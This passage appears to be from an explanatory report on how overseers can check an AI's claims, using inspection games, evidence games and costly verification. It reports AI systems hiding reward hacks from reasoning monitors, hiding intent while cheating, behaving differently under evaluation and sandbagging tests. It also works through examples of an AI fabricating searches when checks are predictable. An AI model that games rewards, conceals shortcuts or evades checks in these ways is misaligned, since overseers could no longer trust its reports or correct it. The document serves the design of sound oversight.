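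Models also misrate factors even when they have no incentive to. In one HotpotQA case, changing any of ten paragraphs changed the answer, but the model credited only one of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mistake about its own workings. A floor helps here too, because it lets the overseer test factors that the model honestly rates as irrelevant.

However, whether a rating counts as wrong depends on the replacements used. In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview and John does well, and the model answers that John is good at maths. The model rated identity at 0, but changing the identities changed its answer, and Zhang and colleagues classify this as a hidden influence of gender. But if the replacement swapped the two people, it also swapped who did well, so even an unbiased model would change its answer.

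### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Training can teach a model to hide things even if the model never works out that hiding them benefits it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

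*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks themselves became 26% more common, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled.

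In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty likely caused the silence.

In this run, the written reasoning worked like a report, and mentioning a shortcut made the penalty more likely. The model tended to score better when it didn't mention a shortcut it had taken, so training reinforced the omission without anyone having to show the model a list of rewards. A developer who uses a report-dependent rule in training therefore has little reason to be reassured by the weak response of Zhang and colleagues' models to a description of the rule.

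OpenAI researchers had earlier deliberately included a monitor of a model's reasoning in the training reward. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a small amount of such training can produce more capable and better-behaved models. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that too much teaches a model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. The overseer then loses valuable information, since monitoring the reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating in coding tasks, while monitoring only actions and outputs caught 60%.

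Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalize shortcuts that it finds by checking the model's work, as long as it doesn't use confessions to choose what to check. If it does, the model can again avoid the penalty by not confessing.

### When many agents lie together

An agent's chance of being checked can also depend on what other agents report. Das and colleagues study an overseer with many agents, and assume that if several equilibria are possible, the agents will settle on the one worst for the overseer. This assumption may be too pessimistic for people who apply for benefits, but it is more reasonable for copies of one AI model, which are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

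In the model, a false claim is worth the same to every agent that makes it, so the agents that earn least from honesty are the first to lie. Suppose honest agents of three types earn 1, 2 and 3, and an agent caught lying loses 4. If the overseer checks 25% of claims to be the middle type and 40% of claims to be the top type, a false claim to be the middle type is worth an average of 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, and a false claim to be the top type is worth 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4. The second amount is more than the lowest type earns by being honest but less than the middle type does, so agents of the lowest type all claim to be the top type, while the middle type stays honest.

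Extra checks on claims to be the middle type would be useless here. The overseer has to check slightly more than half of the claims to be the top type. If each check uses resources, it may instead prefer to tolerate some lying by the lowest type. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding a rule as close to the best as the overseer likes.

This rule is fixed, meaning that the overseer announces a checking probability for each possible report before seeing any. A responsive rule sets the probabilities after the overseer has seen how many agents made each report, so the overseer can react if suspiciously many claim to be the top type. Das and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, responsive rules still do no better than fixed ones. One condition is that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, so each agent takes the checking probabilities as given,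 much as if the overseer had announced them in advance. The result may not hold for an overseer of three AIs, where one report can change the pattern a lot.

It also matters whether the overseer has a fixed budget or pays for each check. In the earlier example with a penalty of 3, a fixed budget of eight checks deterred the AI from lying about one of its ten skipped searches, but not about all ten.

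An overseer that could buy more checks could promise to check 26% of the claims, just above the 25% threshold, regardless of how many claims the AI made. That would take 10.4 checks on average if the AI claimed all 40 searches, but only 7.8 if it admitted skipping ten. If the AI believes the promise, it will be honest, and the overseer will need only 7.8 checks on average. So the ability to buy a few extra checks can be valuable even if the overseer rarely uses it.

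### Keeping the choice of checks secret

Even when checks don't depend on the report, they fail if the AI can find out in advance which claims the overseer will check. If it knew which eight searches the expert would repeat, it could do those properly and make up the other 32, and no penalty would deter it because the checks would find nothing wrong. The overseer should probably announce how often it checks, since deterrence depends on the AI expecting checks, but it has to keep secret which claims it will check.

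According to *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), Gans and Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) makes a general version of this point. Random oversight deters a payoff-maximizing agent from misconduct only if the agent cannot learn of the oversight before acting.

An AI can exploit even partial information about which claims will be checked. Suppose the only available expert is a biologist, and half of the 40 searches are about chemistry. An AI that knows this can safely make up the 20 chemistry searches, even if the overseer picks at random among the biology searches. Rules that base checks on the report also give the AI partial information, because it knows what it reported. For example, if an overseer checks only claims above some threshold, agents may report values just below it.

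Choosing the most useful checks can make them predictable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a scheduler that ranks possible checks by how much they improve the chance of detection per unit of budget, and selects from the top of the list until the budget runs out. This method alone would make the same choices every time the list was the same, so the design also randomizes the assignment of checks, on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games the system. That slightly overstates the problem, because if only ten of the searches matter and the overseer can check all ten, it loses nothing by announcing that it will.

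If checks must be unpredictable, the overseer can wait until the AI has submitted its work, then randomly choose which claims to check. The AI can't discover the selection while working because the overseer hasn't made it yet, though the AI may still learn from the overseer's habits.

Some overseers have to rely on tests instead of checks on real work, perhaps because a single real failure would do too much harm. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a principal that hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned AI that cannot tell the difference may sometimes reveal itself in a test, and the uncertainty may also make it behave better on real tasks. More tests strengthen both effects. But the tests have to look real, and *Truthgate* cites evidence that models can recognize an evaluation and behave differently when they believe someone is watching. Random checks on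 real work need no disguise, because the claims the overseer will check are no different from the rest.

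## Must the overseer commit to its checking rule in advance?

Most of the checking rules described so far assume that the overseer keeps to them, even though it would rather skip the checks once the rules have made the AI honest. Without that commitment, the overseer and the AI each have to guess what the other will do.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. Suppose the AI decides, for each of the 40 literature searches, whether to do it or make it up. As before, the AI gains 1 if a false claim is accepted and loses 4 if it is caught. The overseer loses 1 whenever it checks a claim and 10 whenever it accepts a false one. Checking a false claim exposes it, which prevents the loss of 10. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

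Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the AI never lied, the overseer would stop checking, but then the AI would always lie, the overseer would check everything, and the AI would stop lying again. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. If a share f of the claims is false, the overseer loses 10f on average by leaving a claim unchecked, which equals the cost of a check when f is 10%. The AI is indifferent at the earlier deterrence threshold, q = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

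In every 40 claims, the overseer makes eight checks on average, at a cost of 8. The AI makes up four searches, and the 3.2 that go unchecked cost the overseer another 32. The total is 40, or 1 per claim. If the overseer could commit to checking each claim with a probability of 0.2, or very slightly more, the AI would do all the searches, and the overseer's only cost would be the checks, at 0.2 per claim. The overseer would check about as often as before, and the AI would be no worse off, because its lies were gaining it nothing on average.

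The table shows what happens if the penalty rises or checks become cheaper.

| Cost of a check | Penalty L | Probability of a check | False claims without commitment | Overseer's cost per claim without commitment | Overseer's cost per claim with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the overseer cannot commit in advance, a larger penalty lets it check less often but does not reduce lying. The AI keeps lying at the rate that makes a check barely worthwhile, and that rate falls only if checks take fewer resources or each accepted lie does more harm. The case for replacing frequent checks with large penalties therefore depends on the overseer being able to commit.

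The commitment problem also disappears if checks cost the overseer nothing extra. Suppose it has already paid for eight hours of an expert's time and has no other use for those hours. It then loses nothing by making the eight checks, even if it expects to find no lies. Setting aside a budget that nobody can spend on anything else is therefore a simple form of commitment.

The usual remedy in the literature on inspection games is for the inspector to announce a random schedule and stick to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Maschler. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends it to an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods. In that model, the inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but with commitment the other side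 obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

The last condition matters if an AI submits its claims one at a time and sees each check. Once the checks run out, it knows it can safely make up the remaining searches. In von Stengel's model, the game stops at the first violation the inspector catches. With 40 claims, eight checks and a penalty of 4, his formulas give a probability of about 0.16 for checking the first claim, so that the overseer is likely to have some checks left near the end. The AI is then honest until the checks run out, after which it makes up about 0.9 searches on average. The overseer can avoid this loss by collecting all 40 claims before it chooses which eight to check.

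An overseer could instead wait to see how often the AI lies and adjust its checks to match. Leshem and Tabbach compare these two approaches in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, for cases where enforcement can remedy the harm. Waiting is a poor choice in the example, because an AI that knew the overseer would react to its rate of lying could make up just under 10% of its searches and never face a check. The overseer would lose almost 1 per claim, about the same as in the equilibrium without commitment, and the AI would now gain from its lies.

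### Why proof changes the answer

When agents can prove things, the overseer often does not need to commit in advance. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) shows this with a professor who negotiates a salary with a dean. The professor wants the highest salary possible, and the dean wants the salary to match the professor's value. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, for instance with a letter accepting a paper, and a quarter have a rejection letter that proves they are worth 30.

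If the dean decides what to pay after seeing the evidence, a professor worth 90 shows the evidence and gets 90. A professor with a rejection letter hides it, as in Dye's model. The silent professors are then the half worth 60 and the quarter worth 30, so the dean pays each of them the average, 50.

Suppose the dean could announce binding salaries in advance. Professors would hand over rejection letters only if he paid at least as much for a letter as for silence. But a professor with a rejection letter is worth less than the average silent one, so the dean wants to pay less for the letter. If he measures his loss by the square of the error, paying 50 for both gives an average loss of 150. Paying 50 for silence and 55 for a rejection letter would tell him each professor's type, but would raise his loss to about 206. His best option is to pay 50 for both, which he would also have chosen without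 commitment.

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds in general under four conditions:

- Every type of agent wants the reward to be as high as possible.
- Whatever the overseer believes about the agent, there is one reward it likes best, and it does worse the further the reward moves from that point in either direction.
- An agent can always present all its evidence, and "can pass as" is transitive, as in Green and Laffont's condition.
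- Agents lean slightly towards the truth. An agent that would get the same reward for the whole truth as for part of it tells the whole truth, and there is a tiny chance that any agent reveals everything.

The fourth condition excludes equilibria that rest on strange beliefs. Suppose some professors have both an acceptance and a rejection letter and are worth only 42. If nobody showed any evidence, the dean might believe that an unexpected acceptance letter came from one of them, and good professors would then have no reason to show theirs. The condition rules this out by assuming a small chance that a professor reveals everything. A professor with both letters who did so would show both, so the dean would infer that a single acceptance letter came from a professor with no rejection letter.

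This result bears on the right to remain silent, under which a judge or jury in the United States may not hold a defendant's silence against them. Hart and colleagues argue that a promise to ignore silence makes decisions less accurate, because a decision-maker who can commit does best by drawing the same conclusions from silence as one who cannot. If the dean promised to treat silent professors as if none had a rejection letter, he would pay them 60, and his average loss would rise from 150 to 225. An overseer that promised never to hold a missing test result against an AI would also lose accuracy.

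The sandbagging example in the section on provable claims assumed that the overseer could commit to its schedule of caps, but by the same reasoning that assumption is unnecessary there. Every AI in the example prefers a looser cap. When bias falls with capability, the overseer wants the caps of 0.65 and 0.95 once it knows which AI it has. When bias rises, the stronger AI fails the harder test on purpose, and an overseer that sees only low scores sets the cap at 0.75 for every AI, which is the same cap it would have committed to.

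Commitment becomes valuable again if some agents do not want the highest reward. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, half of professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want as much as possible. The other half have a rejection letter, are worth 30 and want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean cannot separate the two groups. If he paid 30 for a rejection letter and 60 for silence, professors with a letter would hide it, because 60 is closer to 50. He ends up paying everyone 45, with an average loss of 225. With commitment, he can pay 30 for a letter and 70 for silence. Both salaries are 20 away from what professors with a letter want, so they have no reason to hide it, and the dean's loss falls to 50. But he has to pay 70 to professors he knows are worth 60, so the arrangement fails if he is free to change their salary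 afterwards.

### Several agents at once

Ben-Porath and colleagues, in the 2019 paper *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to many agents. Their overseer makes one decision, a, that affects all the agents, such as which of several AIs gets a project or how to divide computing time between them. Its payoff has the form

u₀(a) + Σ uᵢ(a) vᵢ(tᵢ).

Here uᵢ(a) measures how much agent i likes the decision, and vᵢ(tᵢ) measures how much the overseer gains from pleasing agent i when that agent's type is tᵢ. The term u₀(a) covers anything the overseer cares about directly. An agent's type may reverse its preferences but not change them in any other way, so the model covers a task that some AIs want and others would rather avoid. The agents' types are independent, and each agent can present all its evidence at once.

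To find the best mechanism, Ben-Porath and colleagues set up a separate "auxiliary game" between the overseer and each agent. The agent shows whatever evidence it likes, and the overseer gives its best estimate of vᵢ. The overseer loses the square of its error, and the agent wants the estimate to be high or low, depending on its preferences. The dean and the professor were playing this game. The overseer then makes the decision that is best given the estimates from all the games.

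Suppose AIs A and B compete for one project. A's plan has the same possible values and evidence as the professor, so the overseer's estimate is 90 if A shows good evidence and 50 otherwise. B never has evidence, and its plan is worth 55 on average. The overseer gives the project to A if A proves a value of 90, and to B otherwise. Sometimes A's plan is worth 60 but A can't prove it, and the overseer would have done better to choose A. No mechanism can give A the project in that case without also giving it to A when its plan is worth 30.

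Ben-Porath and colleagues prove three things about all problems of this kind. First, the overseer can do as well without commitment as with it. Second, it never needs to randomize. Third, it loses nothing by requiring a very strong form of incentive compatibility, in which an agent does best by telling the truth even if it knows all the other agents' types and what evidence they will show. In the example, A wants to raise the overseer's estimate of its plan whatever B does. The third result would be useful to an overseer of several AIs that might read one another's files.

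With a single agent, a binding promise cannot improve on the equilibrium without commitment. If the evidence has fully revealed the agent's type, the overseer already makes its best decision. Otherwise the agent belongs to a group whose members the overseer cannot tell apart and treats as average. A better-than-average member would have proved its type if it could, since both it and the overseer would benefit, and no promise can supply the evidence it lacks. A worse-than-average member may be hiding evidence. To get that evidence, the overseer would have to promise the agent better treatment than it gets by hiding, but the overseer wants the information only so that it can treat the agent worse.

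Ben-Porath and colleagues contrast this with ordinary mechanism design problems, where types differ in their tastes. For example, an insurer may separate its customers by offering partial cover at a low price, which only careful drivers accept. Once a driver has accepted, the insurer knows that the driver is careful, and both would gain from switching to full cover. But if careless drivers expected that switch, they would choose the cheap policy too. The insurer therefore has to commit to a contract that it will later want to change. The overseer does not have this problem when evidence separates the types.

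### Turning checks into evidence

Some problems with costly checks can be restated as evidence problems. Suppose again that several AIs compete for one project, and let p(t) be the chance that an AI wins if it reports a plan of value t. The overseer checks that report with probability q(t), always before awarding the project, and rejects the AI if it lied. An AI that falsely reports t therefore wins with probability p(t) − q(t). The AI with the worst plan has the most to gain from lying, and it wins with probability p₀ if it is honest. The lowest checking probability that keeps it honest is q(t) = p(t) − p₀.

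If a check costs c, the overseer's average gain from an AI with a plan of value t is then

p(t) × t − c × q(t) = p(t) × (t − c) + c × p₀.

The right-hand side no longer contains the checks. It is as if every plan were worth c less and the overseer earned a bonus for giving the worst plan a chance. The only remaining constraint is that no plan can have a lower chance than the worst one. The same constraint would apply if every AI except one with the worst plan could prove its plan's value for free.

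For example, suppose three AIs have plans that are equally likely to be worth 20, 50 or 80, and a check costs 8. Plans worth 50 and 80 count as 42 and 72 after subtracting the cost of a check. A plan worth 20 counts as 20 − 8 + 8/(1/3), or 36, because the bonus of 8 is divided by the plan's probability of one in three. The overseer therefore values an AI that proves nothing at 36. The overseer names one AI as the default and chooses a rival only if the rival can show a plan that counts as more than 36, which means a plan worth 50 or 80. This is the favoured-agent mechanism, and the earlier formula for its threshold also gives 36.

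Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that the translation finds the best mechanism but does not carry over the result about commitment. In the evidence problem, an AI with a plan worth 80 proves its value at no cost. In the original problem, the AI only reports 80, and the overseer has to spend 8 to confirm a report it already believes. The overseer would rather skip the check, as in the inspection game. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule for a listener who can make one check avoids this difficulty because the check costs nothing. They were the first to show that an overseer using the best such rule would not want to depart from it.

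An overseer can therefore avoid the need for commitment by asking the AI to supply the proof, or by arranging for checks to cost nothing when it decides whether to run them. Both options are available for the 60 theorems with Lean certificates, but neither is available for the 40 literature searches unless the expert's time is already paid for.

### When the agent chooses how good its work will be

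The results on evidence treat the frequency of each agent type as given. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) studies an agent that can influence these frequencies. The agent wants the overseer to accept its proposal. It first chooses how the proposal's quality will vary around a fixed average, and more variation costs it more. It can then prove the quality to the overseer.

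Suppose an AI writes many programs whose quality averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it loses almost nothing by concentrating its effort on some of them. The overseer gains the quality minus 0.6 from each program it accepts, so it wants to accept anything above 0.6. An AI that knows this brings five-sixths of its programs up to exactly 0.6 and leaves the rest at 0. The overseer sees perfect evidence about every program but gains nothing, the same as if it had rejected them all without looking. Preusser shows that this outcome is typical without commitment.

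If the overseer can commit to a bar of 0.8, the AI brings five-eighths of its programs up to 0.8, and the overseer gains 0.2 from each of those, or 0.125 per program written. With a bar of 1, the AI brings half of its programs up to 1, and the overseer gains 0.2 per program written. But the overseer has to be willing to reject a program of quality 0.7 that it would like to use, and it will be tempted to accept such a program once the work is done.

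If concentrating its effort is harder for the AI, a high bar may lead it to give up and leave every program at 0.5. Preusser finds that the overseer may then have to promise to accept some very poor work, so that the AI loses less when its effort doesn't produce excellent work. The best rule has two cutoffs. The overseer accepts everything above the upper cutoff, nothing between the two, and possibly a fraction of the work below the lower one. Preusser considers this unrealistic for a judge, who would have to convict some defendants who are probably innocent. It would also be hard to defend for software.

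The agent's choices here change the quality of the work, which is the important difference from the professor example. If they change only what the agent can prove, commitment may still be worthless, under conditions that Preusser credits Ben-Porath and colleagues with finding. Training pushes a model towards whatever the overseer accepts, so the case in which quality depends on the overseer's standard is probably more relevant to AI. A developer that accepts any work worth having should expect work that only just meets that standard.

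### Binding the decision or binding the check

An overseer may be able to commit to some things and not others. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, distinguishes committing to a rule for checks from committing to the decisions that follow them. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm. The firm knows the strictest limit under which it would stay in business, and the regulator can learn this by paying for an inspection. The firm can always refuse the limit and shut down, which leaves both with nothing.

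A regulator that can commit to everything inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a looser limit. It has to commit to this reward in advance, because after inspecting a firm it knows that a stricter limit would be enough, and it would rather impose that. It also has to commit to inspecting at random, and Ahmadzadeh points out that outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether it was doing so.

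Suppose the regulator can commit in advance to its decisions but not to its inspections. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose emission standards are law but whose inspection budget depends on Congress each year. Such a regulator can make its inspections credible by announcing that a firm which asks for an inspection and does not get one will face an impossibly strict limit. Without an inspection, the firm would shut down and the regulator would get nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. It does as well as a regulator that can commit to both decisions and inspections but does not inspect at random.

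A regulator that can commit only to its inspections never does better than this, and may do worse. It may have to inspect some firms that are not worth the cost. Otherwise it would be tempted to loosen the limit for the firms it had not inspected, knowing that some had shut down because the limit was too strict. However, if every firm is worth inspecting, the regulator only needs to promise to inspect any firm that asks.

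These inspections are easier to sustain than those in the inspection game because the firm requests one without revealing its type, so the regulator learns something useful by inspecting. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, develop this point into a general theory. If a designer cannot promise to ignore what it learns, an agent may have a reason to misreport, and the usual revelation principle fails. They therefore treat how much the designer learns as part of the mechanism. For an overseer that cannot commit, a detailed report can be worse than a vague one because it leaves the overseer nothing to learn by checking.

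The self-imposed penalty works for the AI that carries out repairs. In that example, the AI could make repairs of up to 0.2 freely and ask for a check if the right size was 0.4 or more, and each check added 0.04 to the overseer's loss. But once the AI asks, the overseer knows that the right size is between 0.4 and 1. Ordering a repair of 0.7 without checking would give an average loss of 0.03, which is less than 0.04, so the overseer would skip the check. An AI whose repair should be 0.3 would then ask too, because its bias makes it prefer a repair of 0.7 to one of 0.2.

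Suppose instead that the permission system limits the AI to repairs of 0.2 until someone records a completed check. Skipping the check after a request now gives the overseer an average loss of 0.28, so it will check. The overseer has given up the power to approve a large repair without a check, but it has not promised to check anything. Software that denies permission by default can enforce this limit.

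### People who dislike hiding bad news

Osun and Ozbay (2021), in their own *Evidence Games*, tested the theory that evidence makes commitment unnecessary by having people play a simple game of the kind that Hart and colleagues describe. Under the theory, the outcomes should have been the same with and without commitment, but they differed, and commitment had value. Osun and Ozbay show that an aversion to lying can explain this. Some people reveal bad evidence even if it lowers their reward, and an overseer that can commit can design its rewards to take account of them. According to a summary by Osun's employer, commitment raised the agents' rewards and helped the other side judge them more accurately.

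The professor example shows how this can happen. Suppose a professor dislikes hiding a rejection letter as much as losing 10 in salary. Without commitment, a professor who reveals the letter gets 30 and one who hides it gets 50, so the dislike is too weak to matter. With commitment, the dean can keep the two salaries within 10 of each other, and his best choice is about 53 for silence and 43 for a rejection letter. Professors with a letter then reveal it, and the dean's average loss falls from 150 to about 67. This requires commitment because the dean must pay 43 to someone who has proved they are worth 30.

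The wording of a report may affect how strong this aversion is. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) gave people a choice between two equally safe ways to report, one of which was better for them and worse for the designer. When the experiment presented a misreport as an explicit lie, more people reported truthfully, and the designer did better with little loss of efficiency.

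If training has given an AI some reluctance to state falsehoods, an overseer could use it in the same way. It could ask the AI to state explicitly that it did each search, instead of just ticking a box, and promise fairly lenient treatment for admissions. The overseer would have to keep that promise after the AI had admitted something. These experiments studied people, though, and an AI's reluctance might be weaker or apply only to certain kinds of statement.

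### A published rule run by software

An overseer of AI systems seems well placed to commit to its checking rule, because it could write the rule as a program and publish it. The program would draw eight of the 40 claims at random after the AI had submitted them.

During training, the overseer comes close to real commitment because the same rule runs thousands of times and nobody decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. Penalties are also easy to carry out, because the developer loses nothing by deducting reward. Even if the AI forfeits its reward for a whole report after one lie, the developer can still use the honest searches. The actual rate of checking shapes the model, even if the published rule states a different one. After months of clean results, a developer may cut the rate to save money. If the rate falls below 20% in the example, made-up searches again earn more on average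 than admissions, and further training may bring them back.

After deployment, the AI's behaviour depends more on what it expects. Software can make the random draw of which claims to check trustworthy. Before the AI submits its claims, the overseer can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret random number, then reveal the number afterwards so that anyone can repeat the draw. This addresses Ahmadzadeh's concern that outsiders cannot monitor random inspections, at least for the selection.

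The program cannot make the expert do the work. An overseer short of time could let the program choose eight claims and then approve them unread. As in the repair example, it helps if the system refuses to accept a selected claim until the expert has filed a result, because the overseer then loses the search if it skips the check. As long as a genuine search is worth more to the overseer than the time a check takes, the overseer will prefer to have the check done. But an expert can still file a result after five minutes instead of an hour, and an AI auditor may likewise become less careful when it keeps finding nothing.

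Whoever controls the program can change it, and the AI may know this. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the overseer will carry out its announced checks. Announcing a check probability of 0.2 then deters the AI only as much as a fully trusted 0.1 would, so the overseer has to announce 0.4 and check that often. This costs 0.4 per claim, which is twice the cost with full trust but less than half the cost with no commitment. In this example, a promise is worth making as long as the AI thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it will be kept. An overseer can raise the AI's estimate by handing control of the program to someone who doesn't pay for the checks, or by publishing the results of past draws so that the AI can see that the checks took place.

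## What changes when a check can be wrong or cannot reach the truth?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a check reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the expert recognises a made-up search with probability d and otherwise lets it pass. The overseer then exposes a lie only if it picks the claim and the expert also sees through it, which happens with probability qd. The deterrence condition becomes

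qd ≥ g/(g + L).

If the overseer checks a fifth of the claims and the expert catches 70% of the lies among them, the chance of catching a given lie, qd, is 0.14. For a lie worth 1, the penalty L must then rise from 4 to about 6.1. If L has to stay at 4, the overseer needs 12 checks instead of eight for the 40 searches.

Checking more often can't always make up for a weak expert, because q cannot exceed 1. If d is below g/(g + L), lying is still worthwhile even when the overseer checks everything. For example, with a penalty of 1, deterring a lie worth 1 takes a 50% chance of exposure, so an expert who catches 30% of lies can't deter it. The same expert could deter a lie worth about 0.43, so the check is still useful if the overseer pays less for the claim.

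*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) finds that the necessary penalty grows with the gain from a misreport divided by the chance of detecting it. The most worrying misreport is therefore the one with the highest ratio, even if another offers a larger gain. Suppose the overseer checks a fifth of the claims. A lie that gains the AI 3, and that the expert catches 70% of the time when it is checked, requires a penalty of about 18. A lie that gains only 1, but that the expert catches 10% of the time, requires 49. An AI that knows the expert's weaknesses will choose lies of the second kind, so an overseer that plans around the expert's average record will set the penalty too low.

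### When the check rejects good work

The expert may also mistake a real search for a made-up one. Call the probability of this w. A claim that fails a check ends with −L instead of 1, so a true claim earns 1 − qw(1 + L) on average and a false one earns 1 − qd(1 + L). An admission earns 0. The overseer wants true claims to earn more than admissions, and false claims to earn no more than admissions, which requires

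qw(1 + L) < 1 ≤ qd(1 + L).

If w is as large as d, no penalty can achieve this.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. On 500 maths problems, one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so d was about 0.66 and w about 0.16. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones.

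The smallest penalty that deters lying makes qd(1 + L) equal to 1. At that penalty, a true claim loses an average of w/d of the reward, whatever q is, which is 24% for the AI judge. Checking less often with a larger penalty leaves that average unchanged but concentrates the loss on fewer honest claims, as the table shows for the same judge.

| Share of claims checked | Penalty needed | True claims wrongly penalised |
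|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 1 in 31 |
| 2% | 74 | 1 in 309 |

The minimum penalty is enough to deter lying, and a higher one hurts honest AIs. If the overseer checks 20% of claims with this judge and sets the penalty L above about 30, even an AI that did a search does better on average by saying it didn't.

### When the agent makes honest mistakes

Even a perfect check will sometimes punish an honest AI, because the AI may believe a false claim. With a separate penalty of 4 for each false claim and a 20% chance of a check, a mistaken claim earns nothing on average. An AI that is unknowingly wrong on 2% of its searches therefore loses about 2% of its reward. The forfeiture rule is much harsher, since eight checks void about 15% of such an AI's reports, as in the earlier example.

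Making fewer checks voids fewer honest reports, but it can make lying profitable when checks miss some lies. If checks never miss a lie, two are enough to make lying unprofitable under forfeiture, and they void only about 4% of honest reports. If each check misses 30% of lies, however, an AI that did none of the searches can claim all 40 and pass both checks 9% of the time. It would earn 3.6 on average by lying and nothing by admitting the truth. Eight checks would reduce the average gain from lying to almost zero, provided the expert's errors are independent, but would again void 15% of honest reports.

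The overseer could also forgive one error and void the report only if it finds two. With eight checks, it would then void about 1% of honest reports. The drawback is that an AI that makes no mistakes can tell one lie without risk. A second lie isn't worth telling when the claims are worth 1 each, so the overseer loses little. It would lose much more if the AI could use that lie on the one claim that mattered.

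### Training on an unreliable check

The difference d − w is central when a developer trains a model on the results of imperfect checks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a common training method in *Rate or Fate?*. A checker passes or fails each of several answers to a question, and training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. In their model, if the checker fails wrong answers more often than right ones, wrong answers gradually disappear, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If it fails right answers more often, wrong answers take over. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results.

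This is a weaker requirement than the deterrence condition, because the model in training chooses only between right and wrong answers. If it could also admit that it had no answer, for a reward of 0, a wrong answer would still earn more on average if the checker sometimes accepted wrong answers. Training with a checker that is merely better than chance can therefore make a model answer correctly more often without making it more likely to admit failure.

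Real tests of code are often incomplete and pass some faulty programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on such tests and found that faulty programs did not become more common, which is what the theory predicts when tests are weak but still informative. However, close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the developer could have identified in advance.

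Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage than random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the reward on 40% of questions at random lowered a model's final score on a maths benchmark only from about 76% to 72%. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A developer who measured only initial error rates could easily have thought the second checker was safer.

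### Choosing the test that fits the claim

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies which test an overseer should use when it has several imperfect ones and time for only one. In the model, the agent first reports its type, and the overseer then picks a pass–fail test. Each type has its own probability of passing each test, and any type can fail on purpose.

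Suppose an AI claims to have read in full the papers it cites, and the overseer can quiz it on the papers' methods or their exact figures.

| What the AI really did | Passes methods quiz | Passes figures quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Read the papers in full | 90% | 60% |
| Read the abstracts | 45% | 40% |
| Read nothing | 9% | 10% |

The methods quiz is the better check, even though an AI that read only abstracts passes it slightly more often than the figures quiz. The overseer could give the methods quiz and randomly ignore a third of the passes. An AI that read everything would then pass 60% of the time, as on the figures quiz, while the other two would pass only 30% and 6% of the time. The overseer can therefore use the methods quiz in place of the figures quiz for any purpose, and a dishonest AI is less likely to succeed.

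Ball and Kattwinkel call such a test more discerning for the type in question. If one test is more discerning than every other for a given type, the overseer never needs another test for agents that claim to be that type. They also prove the converse, that if the overseer's chosen test lacks this property, a different test would serve the overseer better for some decision. The property is easiest to recognise when, compared with every other test, agents of the claimed type are more likely to pass this one and agents of all other types are less likely to pass it.

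Sometimes no single test is best. One quiz might expose an AI that read only abstracts, while another might expose an AI that read someone else's summary. The overseer may then have to choose between the quizzes at random, as with Bull and Watson's two documents.

Green and Laffont's requirement that "can pass as" be transitive also has a probabilistic version. Suppose each type has its own test, which it always passes. If type A passes B's test half the time and B passes C's test half the time, the probabilistic version requires A to pass C's test at least a quarter of the time. When this condition holds, the overseer can give each type its own test without losing anything.

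They apply the theory to a seller who can partly verify how much a buyer values a product. The buyer can always walk away, so the worst penalty for failing a test is not getting the product. Suppose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the product costs nothing to make, and buyers find it harder to pass as someone whose value is further from their own. The table follows from their formulas.

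| Chance of passing as a buyer whose value is 0.1 lower | Lowest value the seller serves | Average revenue |
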